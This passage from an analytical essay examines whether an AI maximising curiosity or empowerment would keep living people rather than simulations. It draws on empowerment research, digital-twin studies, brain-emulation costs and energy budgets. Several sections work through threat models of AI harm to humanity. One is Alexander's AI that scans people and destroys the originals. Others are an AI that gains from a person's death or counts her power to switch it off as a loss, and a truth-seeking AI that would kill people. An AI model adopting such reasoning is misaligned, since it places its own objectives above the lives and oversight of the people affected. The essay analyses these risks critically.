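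A simpler problem is that options are easy to manufacture. A gigabyte of memory can hold any of 2^8,000,000,000 patterns, so an AI that can write to it and read it back gains 8 billion bits of empowerment, equivalent to about 15 billion instructions to the good assistant. A designer could rule this out with a sensor that registers only, say, changes to buildings, harvests and health, but would then have to decide what matters in the world.

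A designer who just wanted a capable agent could have ordinary engineering reasons to reward the agent for increasing its own empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated empowerment for AI agents that played language games and browsed the web, and found that it correlated strongly with how well the agents did at their tasks.

### When the AI counts a person's options

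An AI can use the same formula with somebody else's actions and observations in it. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed this in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The laws, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction, tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order. A robot would have to understand words such as "harm" to follow them. Salge and Polani suggested three quantities that need only a model of what actions do:

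- The human's empowerment, which falls if she is injured, trapped or killed.
- The influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses, which stands in for obedience.
- The robot's own empowerment, which stands in for self-preservation.

They demonstrated in small, simple scenarios that the quantities can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that a powerful AI using them would be safe.

With human empowerment, the woman who decides for herself is no longer a defect, because her actions are the input to the channel and the AI's job is to give them more influence on what happens. This fits Musk's hope much better than the earlier measures do, since killing her reduces her empowerment to zero and becoming familiar with her doesn't reduce it at all.

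A person's empowerment score depends partly on how the AI behaves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a given robot policy, so the same woman in the same kitchen can have more options beside one robot than beside another. The definition also lets her respond to events, whereas most of the early work assumed that an agent fixes its whole plan in advance. The score is in bits for the whole period, so one can compare it with the number of bits needed to specify her goal. Specifying one of 16 possible goals takes 4 bits. If her actions can convey only 2 bits before time runs out, no robot could always tell from her behaviour which of the 16 she had.

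The formula scores her position by the best use anyone could make of it. *Goal Revelation* notes that the maximising behaviour is used to score the situation and doesn't predict what the human will do. If a curtain hides an unlocked door she doesn't know about, the plain formula still counts the garden beyond the door among her options.

### Helping without guessing what people want

Most helpful machines are designed to infer a person's goal and then pursue it. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du, Tiomkin, Kiciman and colleagues tried to help without guessing the goal. For example, if a woman is in a hall with eight locked rooms, a robot could guess which room she wants and carry her there, which helps her if the guess is right. It could instead unlock all eight doors, which gives her 3 bits of options without a guess.

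Du and colleagues couldn't compute the exact capacity fast enough for real use, so their program tried random sequences of actions and measured how widely the results spread. They used this substitute in a study where the assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues scaled up the approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), using a learned estimate that worked in a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that raising their version of empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the human does on average, under some assumptions about how sensibly she acts and how varied her goals might be.

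Ellis, Myers, Tuyls and colleagues later applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained a programming assistant to write the code it could predict with confidence and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. It learned from existing code, without anyone rating its suggestions. Eighteen people compared it with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted them 31% more often. In a separate test on hard problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a conventionally trained one.

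This is probably the best practical evidence for human empowerment as a goal. The assistant left the programmer to act when it couldn't predict what she would do. But the simulated programmer was itself a language model, and the training worked for it too, so the method would work equally well in an office with no people.

### More than one person

An AI that empowers one person can do so at the expense of others. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner built small grid worlds with two humans and an assistant. Assistants that maximised one human's empowerment could greatly reduce the other's influence and rewards. In the simplest example, the robot clears boxes from its user's corridor by pushing them into her neighbour's. When the assistant instead maximised the joint empowerment of both humans, the harm to the other human shrank, but the user got less reward.

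So somebody has to decide how to combine different people's empowerment. Adding their bits would treat a thousand people with one bit each as no better than one ruler with a thousand bits and 999 prisoners with none. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by how well she could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, given her limited rationality and the social norms around her. It combines everyone's power in a way that penalises inequality and risk. The AI it describes maximises the result only "softly", meaning it favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one.

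In a simplified version of the penalty, let X be the number of goals a person can reach, and let society's score be minus the sum of 1/X over all people. If two people can reach 8 goals each, their combined score is −0.25. If one can reach 15 and the other only 1, the total number of goals is the same, but the score drops to −1.07. An AI that maximises this score would help the worse-off person first.

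The same formula is dangerous if the list of people can change. Three people who can each reach 8 goals have a combined score of −0.375. If one of them dies and the AI drops her from the list, the score rises to −0.25. If she stays on the list with no reachable goals, the score falls to minus infinity. Whether the AI gains from her death or has a reason to prevent it therefore depends on whether the list keeps people who have died, which the formula for an individual's power doesn't specify.

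### Musk's freedom-of-action proposal

Musk came close to endorsing human empowerment in his interview with Liel Leibovitz for Tablet, which was the 1 December premiere of the podcast "God Coded", according to Christian Today's *Were humans created in God's image?*. He recalled a proposal from Puerto Rico to maximise humanity's freedom of action. In the Chinese translation on 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), the proposal is that people should be as free as possible to do what they want so long as they don't infringe on others.

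The condition has no counterpart in Klyubin's formula, which counts a woman's ability to visit her neighbour and her ability to rob him equally. A joint score would reflect the robbery if it left the neighbour with fewer options, but not a wrong that took none away, such as reading his diary. The phrase "humanity's freedom" also leaves open whether the AI should add up individual freedoms or treat humanity as one agent, which might have enormous powers while most of its members had no say in how to use them.

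He also appears to have moved away from his 2023 hope that curiosity would avoid the question of whose morality to give an AI. Freedom Bunker quotes him in English from the same interview, saying of freedom of action and thought that "those values are not worldwide", but that he likes them and wants to "try to imbue AI with those values". That may be sensible, but it means choosing whose morality to give the AI. An AI with these values would protect people because someone had put the values there, not because it was curious.

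### Does the person have to be alive?

Human empowerment clearly separates some of the candidates. The formula requires an agent that can vary its actions and then observe something. A rock takes no actions. A recording of a woman shows her acting, but nobody can make the recorded woman act differently, so her actions carry no information forward. Salge and colleagues insist on this causal reading, in which one intervenes on the action and sees what changes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly uses empowerment to test for agenthood. By this test, a thing has no real channel for action if its score is close to zero and controls confirm that the result isn't an artifact of the method.

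A simulated woman who can throw a simulated stone has actions and observations, so the empowerment formula applies to her whether or not she feels anything or accurately copies a real person. She might even score higher than the original. A woman who types five characters a second on a 50-key keyboard, and can read back what she wrote, has about 100,000 bits of empowerment over an hour. A simulation that runs a thousand times faster has about 100 million bits over the same hour. A very simple program that fills a gigabyte of memory and reads it back has 8 billion bits, although most people would hesitate to call it a person.

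These results follow from a feature that the inventors wanted. Salge and colleagues call the measure universal because it applies to any agent in any world, and it still gives comparable values if an agent completely changes its body. That is useful for comparing bacteria with chimpanzees. For the same reason, the formula doesn't distinguish living agents from other kinds, so the designer has to specify which agents count. If the designer specifies living humans, they come first because of that choice, as they would if the AI maximised their income or height instead.

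A designer who cares about people could reasonably leave the list open. A company whose customers include both people and software agents might well count both, and anyone who believes that a simulated mind deserves moral consideration would want it on the list.

### More options and better lives

People with more options are often better off. Salge and colleagues observe that most of us would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned, and empowerment is higher in each of the preferred conditions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* refines the measure by counting only the sequences of actions that an agent's budget allows. A traveller who could fly to any of 64 cities if she had the fare, but can only afford the bus to 4, has 2 bits of empowerment under this refinement rather than 6.

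But the formula has no term for how anything feels. Chronic pain doesn't lower a woman's empowerment if she can still do as much as before. An AI that looks only a few minutes ahead would have a reason to keep her awake, because she can do very little while asleep. If it looked a day ahead, it would let her sleep and might even tell her to.

Choosing is harder to reconcile with the measure, because choosing uses up options. A woman at a junction of eight roads has 3 bits of empowerment. Once she sets off down one of them she may have only 1, so an AI designed to maximize her empowerment at every moment would favor her staying at the junction. But people get married, have children, take vows and throw away their cigarettes in order to give something up. An assistant that gives them more options helps them only as long as it also lets them give options up.

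Musk told Leibovitz that his favorite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where, in the Chinese translation, superintelligent machines promote human happiness. Giving people maximum freedom of action might lead to that future, but it might also leave them miserable despite their vast options.

### The six candidates by empowerment

Costs aside, the candidates rank very differently depending on whose options the AI counts.

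| Candidate | What it adds to the AI's own empowerment | Its own empowerment, if the designer counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered rival | Most, for example through obedient machines or blank memory | As high as its maker can arrange |
| Living person | Something, while she can do what machines can't; less than nothing if she may switch the AI off | High |
| Simulation | About as much as the person for mental work, and it needn't have access to the off switch | As high as the person's, or higher if it runs faster |
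| Recording | Little, mainly whether and when to play it | Zero |
| Noise source | Little, mainly whether to turn it on | Zero |
| Rock | A few bits, for where to put it | Zero |

Even Musk's rock can score higher than a person in the middle column. A robot that can put a rock in any of 1,024 places gains 10 bits of empowerment from it, but the robot gains none from a woman who goes where she likes and ignores it, unless it picks her up.

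## Could a recording or a simulation replace a living person?

Scott Alexander doubts that a curious AI would need living people. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals as "unnecessary and inconvenient", and run simulations from the scans. Most of the simulations would be crude, like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Once it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, the AI would simulate a trillion other minds, lose interest in those too, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

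Alexander is half joking, but his scenario exposes a gap in Musk's argument. Most measures give a faithful simulation about the same score as the person, so an AI could find people fascinating and still keep only simulations of them.

Whether a copy is good enough depends on what the AI wants to know. It might be curious about one actual woman and whether she will forgive her sister, about people in general and how often sisters forgive each other, or about minds of any kind and whether every intelligent social species would invent forgiveness. Alexander's AI scans individuals but uses the scans only for the two broader questions, for which copies work best.

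### A lifetime at ten bits per second

A record of everything a person does could be small. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

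People don't process information much faster when finger speed isn't the limit. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Across a dozen activities, the estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

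Eighty years of 16-hour days contain about 1.68 billion seconds, so a lifetime of waking behaviour comes to

1.68 × 10⁹ seconds × 10 bits per second = 1.68 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 2.1 gigabytes.

That would fill less than half of a DVD. Such records for all 8.2 billion people alive would fill about 570,000 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. Musk worried about losing the information associated with humanity, but if these records contained all of it, an AI could keep it in one large data centre.

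However, the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting a different key counts, while hitting the same key a little harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. Whether such details are noise depends on the question, since a neurologist might look for early signs of Parkinson's disease in the timing of those keystrokes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Zheng and Meister themselves leave out dancing and dreaming, because their rates would be hard to define.

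A camera would capture some of what is missing. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second, so a video of the same waking life would need about 1,000 terabytes, half a million times the 2.1 gigabytes.

A camera cannot record thoughts, and many people feel that they think far more than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk's hope that Neuralink implants would let people communicate with computers much faster than their fingers allow. They predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate at only about 10 bits a second. If they are right, a person has fewer unexpressed thoughts than she imagines, but a recording would still miss them.

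A recording also can't be used to answer a question nobody asked the person while she was alive, unless it happens to contain the answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared two-hour interviews about people's lives with a survey the same people took. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, and the rest could be learned only by asking.

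### What a simulation can add to its data

A simulation will answer any question, but a theorem called the *data-processing inequality* limits how much its answers can reveal about the original. Let X be some fact about a woman, D all the data that went into the simulation, and S everything the simulation puts out. If the simulation has no other contact with her, then

I(X;S) ≤ I(X;D).

The proof takes only a few lines. We can add up what D and S together reveal about X in two orders, starting with either one:

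I(X;D) + I(X;S|D) = I(X;S) + I(X;D|S).

The term I(X;S|D) is what the simulation reveals about her to someone who already has the data. It is zero because the simulation uses only the data and perhaps some random numbers unrelated to her, so I(X;S) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|S). The last term can't be negative, so the simulation can't reveal more about her than the data does.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to accept or refuse a job abroad, and the only data is the opinion of a friend who is right nine times in ten. That opinion carries 0.53 bits of information about her decision. A simulation that reproduces the opinion nine times in ten will match her decision with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so one run carries only 0.32 bits. If the simulation's errors are random, an AI could run it a thousand times, almost certainly work out what the friend thought, and get the full 0.53 bits.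 The other 0.47 bits would have to come from the woman or from somebody else who knows about her plans.

D includes the builders' file on her and whatever they know about other people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes a similar point about *digital twins*, programs that answer questions as a particular person would. No set of inputs fully captures anyone, so every twin is "by design a lossy representation".

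The theorem applies less strongly to a real AI than to an ideal one. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain nothing from a simulation built on data it already had, but a learner with limited computing power may have to run the simulation to find out what its data imply. A weather forecast, for example, contains only information already in the measurements and the laws of physics, but forecasters have to run a simulation to extract it. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for observers with limited computing power.

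The limit also loosens as the data get richer, and a complete brain scan would provide very rich data. Based on Bartol's measurements, storing the strengths of a person's synapses would take about 59 terabytes, 28,000 times the size of the behavioural record. Perhaps very little of that matters. Zheng and Meister allow 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and under 4 gigabytes for everything a person could learn in 100 years without sleep, and conclude that a brain never needs to represent more than about 5 gigabytes. They concede that some learning might bypass perception, though they know of no convincing account of how. If they are right, the information that makes someone who she is would fit in about 5 gigabytes, but somebody would first have to work out which 5 gigabytes to copy.

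Even a perfect scan of a person goes out of date, because much of what she does next year will depend on her surroundings. To stay accurate, a simulation would need ongoing data about those surroundings, which include people who respond to what she actually does.

### Digital twins and the people they imitate

Nobody can scan a living brain in anything like that detail, so today's simulations of individuals rely on language models and personal data. For the first version of their study, in 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. The simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as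 accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added information from other surveys.

| Source of the answers | Match with the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
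| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the 2024 measure, the simulation's 72.8% would count as 92% of the participants' own consistency. That figure makes the simulation seem closer to a replacement than it is, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure while ignoring every difference between people. The simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

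The simulations predicted what people said about themselves better than how they acted when money was at stake. Participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey data missed the participants' choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between the two sessions. The simulations' choices were too rational, and adding more personal data didn't fix this.

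In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on subjects from luxury goods to misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. A correlation of that size explains about 4% of the variation between people. If the answers followed a bell curve, each twin's answer would provide about 0.03 bits of information about how the person it copies differs from the rest.

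Most of the personal data made hardly any difference to accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the full twins scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the model given no personal data scored 0.734. The twins' answers were closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they were imitating. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

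Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but none of the others they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, raised the average correlation above about 0.23. Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations did better on this point, agreeing with the actual participant 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The questions may explain part of the difference. Park's simulations answered standard questions about attitudes, which a life story gives many clues about, while Peng's twins faced situations that were new to them. A curious AI would presumably care more about new situations.

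Other studies are similarly cautious. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires and warns that a low average error isn't evidence of individualised behaviour, because many models stay close to what is typical. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing tests don't establish how far digital twins could reduce the need to measure real people. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a machine should imitate someone more convincingly than her friends can.

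Life events are harder to predict than survey answers. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest for 160 research teams. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, covering the period from a child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

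The teams had far less data and far weaker programs than a superintelligence would have. But some of what they lacked may not have been in any file on the families. If a factory closes in another town because its owner dies, no amount of computing on a family's records will predict the layoff. Nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation comes from events like this.

### Predicting people in general

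Groups should be easier to predict than individuals, because errors about different people partly cancel. The best-known attempt to model human behaviour in general is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

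Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also worked on a familiar experiment retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on a reasoning test unlike anything in its training.

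Critics doubt that Centaur predicts human choices by simulating human cognition. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have answered "J" throughout and predicted the human choices badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks, so it was probably relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Its predictions were better with the real instructions, so the instructions did have some effect.

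Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur themselves and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A critique titled *Centaur: A model without a theory* says that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method would model almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a mind produced them. But the trained model is fairly specific to people. In one test, it predicted human moves in simple games with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's moves with only 35%.

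A program that predicts people's choices from their earlier choices, without explaining them, could be enough for an AI that only wanted forecasts. But it would give little help to an AI that wanted to understand people, which would still need to find out what goes on in their heads.

Opinion surveys are a more favourable case for simulation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation built without interviews or individual records. The simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the simulated results to match the real ones. Using the national average for every group would have raised that to 5.6%.

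Group averages are also harder to predict in unfamiliar studies. The average answer of Peng's twins typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculated that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people.

### Copying a brain

Alexander's AI would start from brain scans, so it wouldn't be limited to what people had said in interviews. This approach is called *whole-brain emulation* and is at an early stage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

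In 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A simplified simulation based on the diagram correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Also in 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which required 1.4 million gigabytes of images. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up more than a trillion gigabytes, though the description of its connections extracted from them would be much smaller. A wiring diagram also omits much that affects how the cells behave, including many of the chemical signals between them.

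The researchers who made these maps worked on dead tissue. With such methods, the AI would discard people in the act of scanning them, so it couldn't check its emulation against the original afterwards. Peng and colleagues found the faults in their twins only because the people were still available to answer the same questions.

### What only the original can settle

The strongest argument for keeping living people is that an observer who wants the truth about the actual world needs evidence from it. If a scan misses a hormone that affects a woman's temper, every simulation built from that scan will get her temper wrong. Running a million simulations would not reveal the error, because they would all share it. Musk wants an AI that tries to understand the universe, and such an AI would have a reason to observe real people even if it had excellent models of them.

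The argument is strongest for an actual individual. If a simulation gets each of a woman's decisions right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right and about a one-in-23,000 chance of getting 1,000 right. After a single important error, such as turning down a job she accepted, the simulated woman leads a different life. Regular scans that didn't harm her could correct the drift. Combined with a full record of everything that reached her, they might almost eliminate her advantage over the simulation, but the AI could continue them only while she was alive.

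Killing a person also removes the AI's uncertainty about what she will do. If she dies in March, she makes no decisions in April for the AI to predict. Whether this gives the AI a reason to kill her depends on how its designers defined curiosity. An AI rewarded for having little uncertainty left has a reason to destroy what it can't predict. Alexander imagines an AI designed to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which empties the solar system so that there are no positions left to learn. An AI rewarded for the total amount it learns would lose whatever it could still have learned from her.

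The same problem limits the argument when applied to all of humanity. A planet with only machines on it is just as real as one with people, and an AI that wanted the truth about it would study the machines. The need for real evidence is a reason to observe people while they exist, but it doesn't require people to exist. Musk's 2026 version avoids this problem only if the AI specifically wants to see how humanity develops, and in that case the AI's designers have chosen humanity as the subject.

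Living people still have a clear advantage for questions about people in general, because simulated populations do badly in unfamiliar situations and real customs keep changing. That advantage would end if simulations kept predicting new behaviour so accurately, for so long, that the AI learned nothing from further checks. Until then, the AI would need to check simulations against living people, though a sample would be enough.

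Living people have the least advantage over a simulation when the AI is interested in minds of any kind. The data-processing inequality gives them no advantage over a simulated mind that never existed in nature, because that mind isn't a copy of anyone and the AI can study it directly. People are still useful evidence about which minds evolution tends to produce, but they are one species among many, and an AI could learn much of the same from genomes, fossils and libraries.

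## What happens to the ranking when attention and resources have a price?

A simulation can stand in for a living person on many questions, but it uses electricity, and the rankings so far have ignored the resources needed to study each subject. An AI with limited energy or attention has to compare what each subject yields with the resources it requires.

Suppose an AI has five kilowatt-hours to divide between studying people and studying the storms on Jupiter. In this invented example, each successive kilowatt-hour spent on people yields 50, 30, 15, 8 and 4 bits, and each one spent on storms yields 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. Spending all five on people yields 107 bits, compared with 80 for storms. But the AI learns most, 134 bits, by spending two on people and three on storms, because a third kilowatt-hour on people would yield only 15 bits, while a third on storms yields 16.

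In general, an agent gets the most from its budget when a little more spending would earn the same on everything it studies:

(extra gain from A) / (extra cost of A) = (extra gain from B) / (extra cost of B) = λ.

Economists call λ the shadow price, the return on the last unit of the budget. However interesting a subject is, it gets nothing if even the first unit spent on it would return less than λ.

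### What a person and a simulation cost to run

A human body runs on about 100 watts, which it gets from food. Crops store well under 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, and solar panels could turn the sunlight needed to grow one person's food into more than two kilowatts of electricity. People also use energy to heat houses, drive and make steel. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts from all sources, or 2.3 kilowatts per person, and the average American uses about four times that.

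To price a simulation, we need to know how many operations it performs each second and how much energy each operation uses. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient, but cooling and networking use extra energy, so 10¹² operations per joule is still a fair round figure.

The number of operations is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and allows between one and 100 operations for each. It suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the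 chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%.

Carlsmith's figures are for a machine that performs tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Such a machine needn't resemble any particular woman. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that copying her brain's physical workings takes far more computation, and gave separate figures for different levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

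| What the machine reproduces | Operations per second | Power at 10¹² operations per joule | Human bodies that would run on the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's abilities (Carlsmith, low end) | 10¹³ | 10 watts | 0.1 |
| The same (more likely than not enough) | 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 10 |
| The same (high end) | 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 1,000 |
| Every neuron's signals | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt | 10,000 |
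| Electrical activity in every part of every neuron | 10²² | 10 gigawatts | 100 million |
| The chemistry of the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 10 terawatts | 100 billion |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 10³¹ watts | More than the Sun could supply |

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS were the most plausible for a working emulation. At 10²⁵ FLOPS, one simulated person would use about half as much energy as all of humanity does now.

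These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warned that assuming a number of operations and calculating the energy from it "will give you any answer you want". His own figure for the graphics chips of the time was a nanojoule or less per operation, up to a thousand times the energy assumed here. If chips keep improving, simulations will use less energy, while a body will still need 100 watts. But real brain models demand more of computers than these calculations allow for. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations at the scale of mammal brains more than processing power does. Frontier, a supercomputer that performs just over 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second, draws more than 20 megawatts, compared with the one megawatt calculated from the energy per operation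 assumed here.

A simulated person also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the muscles takes roughly a hundred trillion operations a second, and that surroundings convincing to every sense take several hundred trillion. Together these need about half a kilowatt, which is negligible beside the power for a detailed emulation but fifty times the power for the brain in the table's first row. An AI could reduce this by making the surroundings cruder or having many simulated people share them.

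### A person, a simulation and a storm

The next table combines these costs with invented yields. Watching a woman gives the AI 100 bits a day, and a slightly inaccurate simulation of her gives 80. The rival topic, a storm on Jupiter, gives 30 bits a day through a probe that draws 300 watts. The last column adds five kilowatts for the AI's attention, which is the power used by the computers that analyse the incoming data.

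| Subject | Bits per day | Kilowatt-hours per day | Bits per kilowatt-hour | The same, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, body only | 100 | 2.4 | 42 | 0.82 |
| Woman, with her share of the world's energy use | 100 | 55 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Simulation at 10¹³ operations per second | 80 | 0.24 | 333 | 0.67 |
| Simulation at 10¹⁵ | 80 | 24 | 3.3 | 0.56 |
| Simulation at 10¹⁸ | 80 | 24,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
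| Storm | 30 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

The woman ranks first by total yield and the storm last. Per unit of energy, the storm ranks above both the woman with her share of the world's energy use and the middling simulation of her. How much energy use to count for the woman depends on what interests the AI. A woman with only food, and no phone, hospital or train, uses less than a tenth as much energy as one with her full share, but she doesn't live the kind of life that Musk expects an AI to find interesting.

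Whether the simulation beats her depends on how much detail it needs. With these yields, it wins if it uses less than 80% of the power she does. That means fewer than about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second if we count only her body's power, and fewer than about 2 × 10¹⁵ if we count her share of the world's energy use. Both thresholds lie within Carlsmith's range, so we can't tell from the best available estimates which one wins. If the AI needs every neuron's signals, the woman wins easily at today's efficiency.

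People do better when attention is expensive. In the last column, analysing the data costs more than producing it in every row but one, so a subject that yields little is a poor use of the AI's time even if its data is cheap to produce. The woman with her full share of energy then does more than twice as well as the storm and slightly better than the middling simulation. People also already exist and maintain themselves, whereas a simulation first needs chips, software and data about the person. The table leaves out this advantage.

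### Musk's marginal argument

Musk gave his best answer to the problem of limited resources when Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than humans. Musk replied that a curious AI needs scope as well as scale, meaning a variety of things and not only a large number of them. Eliminating humanity, he said, would get the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and they would be identical to the ones it already had. This "minuscule increase" would be worth much less than what the AI would lose, which is whatever information humanity holds and the chance to see how humanity develops.

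This is a better argument than his comparison of people with rocks, because it addresses what the AI would do with the resources it freed. The amounts of energy involved support it. An AI that left Earth its sunlight and collected all the rest would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than one part in two billion. Keeping everyone's body running takes about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

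How much an AI would gain from that last half-billionth depends on whether its returns diminish. An ideal Bayesian learner with d unknown parameters learns about (d/2) log₂ n bits from n observations. Suppose it spends all its sunlight on observing things other than people and has a trillion parameters to learn about them. Taking Earth's share as well would increase n by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and bring it

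0.72 × 10¹² × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 330 bits.

Eight billion people could surely offer more than that, so Musk would be right by a wide margin.

But if fresh topics never run out, the AI's returns needn't diminish. If they don't, twice the sunlight brings twice the knowledge, and the size of the Sun no longer affects the comparison. The AI only has to decide whether it would learn more by using Earth's share of sunlight for people or for the best alternative. Patel raised a version of this point when he suggested that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot. Musk's argument depends on the extra robots being copies, but an AI that valued variety would have no reason to make copies.

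The argument is also weakest at the beginning, when an AI has only Earth to draw on. In the same interview Musk predicted that by the end of 2026 companies would be accumulating AI chips they didn't have the electricity to switch on. He put average American electricity use at 500 gigawatts, which would run about 500 million chips at a kilowatt each. People would be using a large part of the resources such an AI could use itself. It would have to stay curious enough about them to give up those resources until it had so much power from space that their share was small.

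### A small cost is still a cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject Musk's plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI devoted to truth would kill us, because keeping people free, healthy and happy is an inefficient way to discover truths.

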